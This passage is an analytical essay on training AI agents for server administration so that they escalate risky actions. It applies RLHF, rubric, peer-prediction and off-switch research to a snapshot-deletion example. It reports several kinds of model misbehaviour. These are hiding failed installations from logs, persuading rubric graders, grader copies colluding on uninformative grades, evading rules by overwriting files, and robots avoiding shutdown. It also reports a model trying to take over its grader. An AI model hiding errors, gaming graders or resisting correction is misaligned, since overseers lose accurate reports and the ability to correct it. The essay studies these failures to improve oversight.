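In Prendergast's model, the supervisor's opinion is rough, but the worker can't change what she sees. An AI working on a server often can change what its supervisor sees, because it controls which commands are run and what the log records. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer.

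In their analysis, the human sees only part of each attempt, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the attempt that seems more valuable on average. RLHF then trains the model to maximise apparent value instead of true value. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the result can go wrong, each by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that the human overestimates the model's work more than before, and that its apparent value rises.
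- Overjustification means that the human underestimates the work less than before, but its true value falls, because the model has spent something on making a good impression.

The server model would show deceptive inflation if it closed the ticket without mentioning the snapshots it couldn't open, and overjustification if it wrote a four-page risk assessment before every routine restart.

They prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that is worse than the best one, provided that chance plays no part in what the human sees. A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks better than the best one but is worse, its apparent value must exceed its true value by a wider margin than the best policy's does. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger (deceptive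 inflation), its average underestimate smaller (overjustification), or both.

In one example, a model installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The model can also add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the human would rather know about it.

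A log that doesn't mention CUDA has two possible explanations. Either the model never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the failure. Let s be the probability the human gives to the hidden failure. She values such a log at 1 − s × (5 + r), whereas a log with a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better to her whenever

s < 5/(5 + r)

If r is 1, the model learns to hide its errors unless the human is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a concealed failure. With an even chance of a successful installation and s at 50 per cent, the three policies compare as follows:

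| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

More suspicion doesn't always help. If the CUDA installation is likely to fail, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but a very suspicious human will read silence about CUDA as a concealed failure. The model then attempts the installation so that the log has something in it, which is overjustification. In another example, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the model requests a long log that the human doesn't want to read. With an even chance of success, the trained model produced the long log when the human put the chance that silence meant success at only 10 per cent, but when she put it at 90 per cent, the model skipped the installation and let her assume that it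 had worked.

Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the human sees and believes. With simulated humans, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the model suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the human's choices how she values each outcome. Somebody also has to specify the human's beliefs. Small mistakes in them do little harm if the feedback is otherwise sufficient, but an engineer probably has no definite belief about most of what happens on a large system.

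These examples are deliberately tiny. Lang and colleagues cite evidence from language models in two other 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, where deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators saw only part of the work or had little time. Research in 2026 has found similar behaviour in models graded by other models.

### Written rubrics and model graders

A rubric replaces a general impression with a checklist. For each task, somebody writes down criteria and gives each one a weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is

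(sum of the weights of the criteria it meets) / (sum of all positive weights)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Rubrics make grading cheap and consistent, and they let a senior engineer's knowledge reach tickets that she never sees. She can write that nobody should delete files unread, and a model grader can apply this to thousands of tickets.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that summing the points lets a response that misses a critical criterion make up the lost reward on easier ones. Suppose the rubric for the snapshot ticket gives 4 points for opening the files and 1 point each for a summary, a list of affected systems, a recovery plan, a stated probability, the name of the files' owner and a reason for the urgency. A model that deletes the files unread but writes a thorough report scores 0.6, while one that reads every file and writes nothing scores 0.4. The developer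 can instead give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets all of them, but must know in advance which criteria are critical.

Models also learn to persuade the grader that they have met the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who found that models wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader. He and colleagues proposed adding criteria against such tricks. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the task called for. After 600 training steps, all eight responses to the same prompt got full marks in 41.2 per cent of cases. When every response gets the same score, training on that score can't teach the model which responses are better.

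To measure the effect of these claims, the researchers had another model regrade suspicious responses, quoting the supporting text for each criterion. This works for a missing derivation, because the grader can check whether the derivation is on the page. It would help less with a sentence such as "I confirmed that no team needs these snapshots", which the grader can quote without learning whether it is true. The grader would also need the command log, and even then could confirm only that the model being graded opened the files, not that it weighed the risk sensibly.

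*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the model never optimises for exactly the same checklist twice. This would make it harder for the server model to learn a fixed template of reassuring phrases. But if the whole rubric omits tax inspections, leaving out parts of it won't fix the omission. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and tries to repair them before training starts.

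It is hard to tell when a rubric has been gamed. *Rubric Dropout* has two models grade the same responses every 20 steps, the one that sets the training reward and a stronger one from another family. It then counts the criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger one rejects. The paper acknowledges that the stronger grader can also be wrong. On questions of risk, both could easily miss the same problem, since neither has information about what the finance department keeps.

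Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by deliberately biasing the grader. Because they know the bias, they can see when the model starts to exploit it. They use this to study how easily models discover different biases and how much the models gain from them, and to test an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of the hacking. The server model's developer could do the same with, for example, a grader biased towards long risk assessments. That would show whether the monitoring catches a known bias, but biases that nobody has thought of may be harder to spot.

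### Approving a step before its outcome

A grader who judges a finished ticket sees the result as well as the decision, and a lucky result can mislead her. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, an overseer judges each step by how promising it looks at the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for rewards that arrive later. Suppose the server model moves the snapshots to a temporary folder, and a cleaning program empties that folder overnight. By morning the disk has space and the ticket closes. No command of the model's deleted anything, but training reinforces the move because it led to the reward. Under MONA, each step is trained only on

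its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is her estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The ticket that closes the next morning adds nothing to the reward for moving the files. If the engineer sees no point in the move, the model has no reason to learn it.

The overseer supplies the foresight, so the model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to her. *MONA* describes this as trading multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, which is easier to address. The drawback is that a plan she doesn't understand earns no approval, even if it would have worked.

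Single-step hacking remains a serious problem for the snapshot ticket. Suppose deleting the files closes the ticket immediately and earns a reward of 1, while the engineer gives the deletion an approval of 0.2 and a question to the database team an approval of 0.9. Deleting still scores higher, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9. For the question to score higher, the approvals must differ by more than the immediate reward, or the developer must remove that reward.

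Approval also recreates the yes-man problem, because the model can learn to predict the approver's opinion. The economist Andrea Prat found that information about an expert's actions can hurt an employer by encouraging conformity, while information about the consequences doesn't have this effect. A developer who uses approval because the consequences are unobservable has only information about actions, the kind that can encourage conformity. MONA therefore suits cases where the engineer can recognise a bad step when she sees it and the main danger is long schemes that she can't follow. It helps little when the model understands the databases better than she does.

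### Rewarding an honest report separately

The methods so far all try to grade the judgement itself. A developer can instead ask the model to describe afterwards what it did and what it was unsure about, and reward the honesty of that description. OpenAI's December 2025 work on "confessions" uses a separate reward for this, which does not affect the reward for the task.

The separation matters because the model could otherwise lose reward by admitting what it did. Suppose the server model deleted the snapshots without reading them and earned 1 for closing the ticket. If an honest report earns 0.3 but forfeits the ticket reward, the model ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had earned only the ticket reward. If it keeps the ticket reward, it ends up 0.3 better off. A false report also earns 0.3 if the grader believes it. But when the model keeps the ticket reward either way, it earns more on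 average by being honest, even if the grader catches only one false report in ten, as long as the grader rejects honest reports less often than that.

Such reports could be useful where a model recognises a risk and acts anyway. Rewarding the report separately might reveal the right answers that Bottman and Oblomkov found inside their bluffing models. But a report can't correct a sincere misjudgement, because a model that wrongly believes the snapshots are worthless will honestly report that they are.

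An honest report also does not restore the deleted files. Because the report is rewarded separately, the incentive to delete is as strong as before. If a developer starts using the reports to reduce the ticket reward, the two rewards are no longer separate, and that separation is what made the reports honest. The reward for the report also still depends on the grader's opinion. The grader can check "I did not open the files" against the log, but it can judge only whether "I thought the risk was about 2 per cent" sounds candid. The model could learn to confess the small lapses that graders expect to hear about.

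### Scoring opinions against other opinions

If one grader's opinion is a poor reward, several graders might check each other. Rewarding them for agreement doesn't work, because a grader with an unusual impression will hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better method, peer prediction, for situations such as product reviews, where the right answer never becomes available.

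Their numerical example also applies to two engineers who grade the same deletion. Half of all deletions are sound and half are careless. A sound deletion looks sound to an engineer 85 per cent of the time, and a careless one looks sound 45 per cent of the time. When a deletion looks careless to one engineer, there is therefore still a 54 per cent chance that her colleague will grade it sound, so she would also grade it sound if the developer paid her for agreement.

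In peer prediction, the developer uses an engineer's grade to forecast her colleague's. If she grades the deletion "careless", the developer calculates a 54 per cent chance that her colleague will grade it "sound". If she grades it "sound", the chance is 71 per cent. The developer then scores the forecast against the colleague's actual grade with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, an engineer who thinks the deletion was careless expects a score of −0.69 if she says so and −0.75 if she says "sound", so honesty is her best choice as long as her colleague is honest too.

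The developer needs to know all of these probabilities in advance. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes this requirement with a method that also asks each respondent to predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In the example, an engineer who finds the deletion careless expects 46 per cent of her colleagues to agree, while one who finds it sound expects 29 per cent to call it careless. The group's prediction falls between the two, so the first engineer expects "careless" to be more common than predicted. Her best answer is therefore "careless", even if she thinks she is in the minority. An MIT research group's page, *Bayesian truth serum*, lists applications to medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting.

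Neither method solves the yes-man problem. Miller and colleagues accept that no scoring rule can extract the worker's own finding alone if the worker has a separate clue about what the boss will say. They suggest asking about each kind of information separately. The server model could report both how dangerous it considers the deletion and how dangerous it thinks the engineer will consider it, so that its guess about her opinion need not influence its own rating.

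A more serious problem is that honesty isn't the only stable outcome. If both engineers grade every deletion "sound" without looking, each scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, every time. An engineer who says "careless" instead scores −0.62, so neither has a reason to change. Honest grading scores only −0.63 on average, so the graders are better off when their grades contain no information. They could also grade every odd-numbered ticket "careless" and every even-numbered one "sound". That scores −0.55, which is still better than honest grading, and again neither gains by deviating alone.

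Miller and colleagues discuss several defences against collusion. The developer can subtract another grader's score from each grader's own, so that the group can't gain by colluding. But this removes only the extra reward, and an engineer still loses by deviating from a lazy convention. The developer can also choose the comparison partner at random after the grades are in, which makes secret arrangements harder, or look for suspicious patterns and bring in an outside expert.

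Random partners offer little protection when the graders are copies of one model, because every copy follows the same convention without coordinating. Training can also move copies from honesty to such a convention more easily than it could move separate graders. Suppose a model grades honestly except that it grades a tenth of the cases it finds careless as "sound". If only one of two graders makes this change, its average score falls by about 0.002. If its partner makes the same change, the score rises by about 0.019. A developer who trains the copies on their combined score, or keeps whichever version scores best, will therefore select for uninformative grades from the start.

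The method also assumes that graders make mistakes independently, which isn't true of copies of the same model. When two engineers both find a deletion careless, they are probably responding to something about the deletion, but two copies may agree because both misread the same file name, in which case their agreement isn't evidence that the deletion was careless. Models from different developers might make more independent mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text and may share some errors.

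Comparing some of the models' grades with an honest engineer's would fix this only if, with the numbers above, she were the partner in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Below that share, a model that judges a deletion careless still earns more reward by agreeing with other models that always answer "sound". Giving her comparisons more weight would reduce the share needed, but the reward would then depend mainly on her opinion again.

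## Limiting discretion and teaching judgement outside the reward

A developer who can find neither reliable outcomes nor a reliable grader can stop rewarding judgement. But the developer still rewards the server model for closing tickets, and that reward favours deleting the snapshots over asking about them. The developer therefore has to protect the model's judgement with something other than a reward.

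### Dividing the work between two models

The ticket reward causes harm because the model that earns it also decides when to ask. In the job-design part of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two equally able employees. The best division gives one employee all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all those that are hard to measure. The first gets strong bonuses and works harder, while the second gets weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. The employer can then reward the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the others.

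On the servers, one model would carry out tickets and earn the reward for closing them. A second model, the gatekeeper, would read each proposed command and either let it through or send it to an engineer, and would earn nothing for closed tickets. In the earlier worked example, task work and care then no longer compete, so the developer can raise the task weight from 0.8 back to 1, and care rises from 0.27 to 0.6. Care remains below the ideal because the gatekeeper is only as careful as its starting inclination makes it.

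The formal proof doesn't carry over, because it depends on employees who dislike risk. Every bonus exposes them to some risk, and the best division of tasks limits what the employer pays them to bear it. Ordinary reward training has no risk aversion, and without it, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives no reason to prefer one division of tasks over another. In *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), workers don't mind risk, but firms still narrow each job because workers neglect poorly rewarded tasks. Firms have less reason to do this when workers have moral standards, so a developer who can teach a model good judgement has less need of a gatekeeper.

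Some duties are also hard to separate. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that a worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. Likewise, deciding which files to open is part of both closing the snapshot ticket and judging its risk, so the acting model will still have an incentive to skip the reading.

The larger drawback of a gatekeeper is that it lacks information the acting model has. Suppose 80 per cent of proposed deletions have a 5 per cent risk of being wrong and the other 20 per cent have an 80 per cent risk. The acting model has read the files and can tell the two kinds apart. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 4 and a question as a loss of 1, acting on the first kind and asking about the second gives an average loss of 0.36 per proposed deletion. A gatekeeper that sees only the commands has to treat all deletions alike. Their average risk is 20 per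 cent, below the 25 per cent threshold for asking, so it allows them all, and the average loss is 0.80.

The gatekeeper could open the files itself, but then two models do the same reading. It could instead rely on the acting model's summary, but the ticket reward would train that model to write summaries that are too reassuring. A reasonable compromise is for the gatekeeper to read the files only when a mistake would be serious.

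### Rules that a program can check

Employers who can't measure a job well often restrict what the employee may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employee who divides the working day between the job and personal business. The employer can forbid a personal activity but can't ration it, just as an office can ban private calls more easily than it can limit them to 2 per cent of working hours. The weaker the bonus for the main job, the more activities the employer should forbid, because a weaker bonus does less to keep the employee working. A salesperson on commission should therefore have more freedom than a salaried official, and the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that nobody can measure.

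The activity to forbid is the one employees are most tempted to overdo, which isn't necessarily the least useful one. For example, a company may need to restrict deleting files rather than restarting databases, even if deleting files is more useful, because it is the quickest way to close a ticket.

The simplest such rule is mandatory escalation, in which the system holds every irreversible command until an engineer approves it. Techzine's account of the PocketOS deletion faulted the infrastructure for lacking such a check. Suppose a wrong deletion is as bad as 500 questions to the engineer, and 1 per cent of deletions are wrong. Among 1,000 deletions, the 10 wrong ones would be as bad as 5,000 questions, so asking 1,000 questions is worthwhile even if the engineer catches only half of the mistakes. For restarts, where a mistake might be as bad as 4 questions and 2 per cent go wrong, the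 same rule would require 1,000 questions per 1,000 restarts to prevent harm equivalent to at most 80 questions.

A system can block a command, but it can't easily force a model to work carefully before issuing one. To encourage that care, a developer can attach penalties to checkable steps. In *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), a fixed program examines each action and the state of the system before it. If the action breaks a rule, the text that produced it gets a penalty. If it fulfils an outstanding duty, such as reading a file before changing it, the text gets a credit. The model still gets the usual reward for finishing the task, and the training algorithm scales the two signals separately so that neither dominates.

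The penalty also gives the model something to learn from when all its attempts at a task fail and earn the same reward for results, because attempts that destroyed something still score lower than those that didn't.

Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where a model types real commands into an isolated computer system and a program can flag destructive ones, such as deleting a directory or dropping a database. Qwen3-4B took 3.71 harmful actions per attempt under outcome-only training and 0.66 with the method. It also took about 13 productive actions per attempt instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive.

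They draw four criteria for a good penalty from the theory and their experiments:

1. It should apply to a specific action that a program can recognise, and never to a lack of progress, because a model can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. The reward for results should remain the main reason to act. In theorem-proving experiments with a larger model, training on a penalty alone reduced success to almost zero in all three runs.
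3. A credit for the right action should accompany the penalty for the wrong one, so that the model learns what to do instead.
4. The right action should be one that the model already tries sometimes, or that the developer demonstrates, and the target should be hard to game.

The second criterion concerns what they call the inaction trap, which resembles the collapse into constant escalation that Che and colleagues found.

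The sixfold drop comes from a weak model that solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either kind of training, so it can't show that a capable model would become safer while keeping its success rate. In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters did keep a high success rate while breaking almost no rules, whereas models trained only on outcomes broke rules in nearly every attempt. One rule was to read a file before changing it, as the snapshot ticket requires. Li works for a company that sells phone-calling agents, and a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction. The results therefore call for some caution, and independent replication would help.

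A more important limit is that the model can follow all these rules and still earn the reward for the outcome. The server model can read the snapshots and still close the ticket, so a small penalty for not reading them is enough to change its habits. A rule that it must ask an engineer first is different if the ticket stays open while the engineer thinks, because asking then forfeits the ticket reward. The penalty for not asking has to be larger than that whole reward, unless the developer gives credit for tickets that close after the engineer answers.

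### What rules miss

A rule restricts only the actions its wording covers. If it requires approval for the delete command, the model can still, without approval, overwrite the files with empty ones, or shorten how long the system keeps snapshots and let a cleanup program remove them. The developer can instead require approval for any irreversible change, but then a program has to recognise such changes, which takes some of the judgement the rule was meant to replace.

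Other decisions have no relevant rule. Li and Shi found this with simulated airline customers, where the model succeeds by doing what the customer wants within the airline's policy. General rules about careful procedure made the model avoid risky bookings altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy didn't have this effect, but training with them raised the average reward only from 0.10 to 0.35, while outcome-only training raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. Their explanation is that a rule can exclude forbidden changes but can't identify which permitted change the customer wants.

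They also let the model criticise its own work. This was much better than the rules at finding failures after the fact, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a measure that combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were right. But using it as a training reward drove success to zero. A developer could therefore use such criticism to choose which tickets an engineer should audit, without rewarding the model for passing it.

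### Letting the better-informed party decide within limits

Rules also waste what the model knows. Before his paper with Milgrom, Holmstrom studied delegation, asking how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who is better informed but wants something slightly different. In his model, the boss doesn't pay for results and only chooses which decisions the subordinate may take.

Suppose a server holds plenty of old files, and the right amount to delete is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400 gigabytes. Only the model, having read the files, knows the right amount, but its ticket training makes it delete a fixed amount too much. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the error. If x is the model's excess, the best limit is 400 − x gigabytes:

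| Model's excess | Best limit | Typical error with the limit | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB | 360 GB | 37 GB | 40 GB |
| 80 GB | 320 GB | 69 GB | 80 GB |
| 160 GB | 240 GB | 109 GB | 160 GB |
| 200 GB | 200 GB | 115 GB | 200 GB |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. A developer who allows no discretion and always deletes 200 gigabytes has a typical error of 115 gigabytes, so even a model that tends to delete 160 gigabytes too much is slightly better than a fixed rule if it has a limit. The limit should tighten as the bias grows, and at an excess of 200 gigabytes the company gains nothing from the model's knowledge.

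In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. An engineer who approves deletions she has no time to examine has only formal authority. Requiring the model to escalate to her then leaves the decision with the model, even though it appears to be hers.

These economic models usually assume that the boss knows the subordinate's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats both the bias and the accuracy of the agent's beliefs as uncertain. It proves that a person should hand over every possible decision only if she would come to share the agent's preferences on learning what it believes and wants. Almost no real system meets that condition, but a much weaker one is enough for handing over a particular kind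 of decision.

One of the paper's examples shows the trade-off. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. When she decides alone, she always opens it and averages 2. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, this would raise her average to 2.33. But his private gain from opening is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, which reduces her average to 1.92. His information adds 0.33 to her average and his different aims reduce it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. (The paper's summary makes the gap look wider because it omits two of the good decisions in its table.) If his private gain were only half a unit higher or lower than hers, he would make the same choices as if he shared her aims exactly, and she should delegate.

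Good calibration isn't necessary either. In another of their examples, the agent gives a 60 per cent chance of rain whenever it will certainly rain and a 40 per cent chance whenever it certainly won't. Someone who thinks rain has an even chance would do at least as well letting this agent handle any simple bet on rain as deciding it themselves, even though the agent's probabilities are far off. Similarly, a server model could be trustworthy on restarts even if its stated risks are wrong, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold.

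Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent changes which decisions come up. A model with access to a thousand servers can make the same mistake on all of them at once, which an engineer working by hand could not do. They suggest learning from experience when to delegate, but note that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The developer therefore has to set limits on deletions before seeing what goes wrong.

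### Escalation that follows from uncertainty

All these limits come from outside the model, but a model that was unsure what its developer wanted would have its own reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to stop it.

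Let U be the action's value to the human, with doing nothing worth 0. Acting is worth the average of U. If the robot asks, a human who knows U and decides correctly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it otherwise, so asking is worth the average of

max(U, 0)

This is always at least as large as both U and 0, so on average asking is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. If deleting the snapshots has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 4, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9.

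The difference equals the chance of harm times its size, here 0.1 × 4. The game subtracts nothing for the human's time. If it subtracted something, asking would be worthwhile when that amount was less than the difference, which is the same rule that sets the escalation threshold. The new element is that a robot with this goal has a reason to ask without being rewarded for it, because it learns something about its own goal from the human's answer.

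The result depends on the human being right. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of human error. Let p be the model's probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it isn't. Suppose the engineer blocks a good action with probability w and approves a bad one with probability v. Asking then beats acting when

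(1 − p) × (1 − v) × L > p × w × G

The left side is the harm that she prevents, and the right side is the good work that she blocks. (Their theorem as printed replaces one probability with its complement, but the proof has it right.) With G = 1, L = 4 and an engineer who approves one bad action in five, the model should still ask as long as she blocks good actions less often than this:

| Model's confidence that the action is good | Highest tolerable rate of wrongly blocked actions |
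|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 0% |

An overconfident model therefore stops asking an engineer who is nearly always right. Suppose an action has a 90 per cent chance of being good, but the model puts the chance at 99.9 per cent, and the engineer wrongly blocks one good action in a hundred. Asking would have an expected value of 0.81, but the model acts alone, which has an expected value of 0.5. A model that is completely certain its actions are good will bypass anyone who ever blocks a good action.

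Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar result for a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to ask is

σ² × R − |μ| × C

where R measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. More uncertainty makes a robot easier to correct, but beyond a certain point it also makes the robot less useful, and this cost grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

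*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot has information a human lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose an engineer sensibly blocks all deletions of a certain kind because most are harmful, but in one case the model has read the files and correctly identified them as worthless. If it can't convey this, asking for approval prevents a useful deletion. More surprisingly, giving the robot a limited way to explain itself can make it defer less often.

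Uncertainty also protects only against the errors it covers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that has the right uncertainty about what the human wants, but also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong in its goal. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, but the faulty robot values it at either 2 or 54, so it goes ahead whatever she says. Her average loss from this is 2.5, which is more than she could gain in the rest of the game. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers instead build in obedience to the switch as a separate mechanism, she can order a safe action worth 1 and shut the robot down if it turns out to be faulty. She then gains 0.9 on average.

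Carey then lets the robot avoid the place where the switch works, and the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound robot shut down, so it produces nothing. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, so it will avoid the switch if doing so brings even the slightest advantage. A developer who tries to reward the server model just enough for asking faces much the same difficulty.

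*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states this difficulty as a theorem about five conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a system that accepts correction. No single reward whose total an agent maximises can satisfy all five in every environment of a certain class, where the agent can switch itself off and overwrite its own reward. Most servers give an agent no way to overwrite its reward, but Hacker Opus did try to take over its grader. Like Carey's example, the theorem supports using a small stopping mechanism outside the reward, which the developer can test separately.

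The main obstacle to using the off-switch argument is that it assumes a robot that tries to serve the human and treats her decisions as evidence about what that involves. Nobody knows how to give a trained system that goal, and rewarding the server model for closed tickets does not make it uncertain about what serving her involves.

### Teaching principles and examples

Developers have tried to supply such a goal in writing. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. The January 2026 version acknowledges that waiting for a human can take a lot of time on long tasks, and asks the model to reduce this delay, for example by asking its question while continuing other work or by keeping its choices reversible. It also calls for special care before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. On the snapshot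 ticket, a model that followed this advice might direct the backup to another disk, ask about the snapshots and carry on with the next ticket.

OpenAI puts more weight on prior agreement in its equivalent document, the Model Spec. Since September 2025, it has asked agents to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which can specify acceptable side effects and when the agent must stop for approval. This is close to delegation within limits. Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons, and argues that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong general lesson, such as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. Neither approach sets a numerical threshold for escalation.

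Written principles take effect only through training. A developer can have engineers write out how they would handle difficult tickets and train the model to imitate those responses. The engineers can be wrong, as they can when grading the model's work, but imitation training doesn't reward the model for finding their blind spots.

Examples can also teach behaviour that a model never tries on its own and that rewards therefore cannot reinforce. Li and Shi built a task in which a model had to read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The model never read the access file on its own, even when its instructions contained the rule, so every method that relied on rewards alone failed completely. After a single demonstration, training led to perfect success on new versions of the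 task. A server model that never asks questions might also need a demonstration before rewards can work.

Whether such teaching lasts is harder to say. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour, the effect of the ticket reward depends on how firmly the habit was in place beforehand. If the task weight is three times the strength of that penalty, training multiplies the odds of deleting by about 20:

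| Chance of asking before ticket training | Chance of asking afterwards |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A habit mostly survives training if it is very reliable, but mostly disappears if it is only fairly reliable. Very reliable habits also erode slowly, because a model that almost never deletes without asking is rarely rewarded for it. The same weak signal keeps other models escalating needlessly. Without the penalty, the habit is protected only by how slowly it erodes.

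The experiments are less clear-cut than the arithmetic, but they also suggest that later rewards can weaken what a model has learned. The character training in *It's Just a Small Weapon* didn't prevent later cheating, and Hacker Opus kept its good behaviour mainly on tasks that didn't look graded. However, Song and colleagues restored a weakened habit of refusing unanswerable problems by rewarding it during the later training. This favours teaching judgement throughout reward training rather than only once beforehand, although refusing an impossible sum is much easier than judging the risk of a deletion.

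The best argument for teaching is that it applies to situations the rules don't cover. It can also strengthen the model's own inclination to be careful. In the worked example, raising that inclination from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the remaining loss from 0.08 to 0.005.

The developer can't verify judgement taught this way, for the same reasons that it couldn't reward judgement. A model may also learn the principle without the knowledge needed to apply it, like the fine-tuned model in *Act or Escalate?* that calculated correctly with invented probabilities. Taught judgement therefore seems good enough for decisions such as restarts, where an engineer can undo a mistake. For the snapshots, the company should still have a program that blocks deletion of the only copy of anything until somebody approves it.
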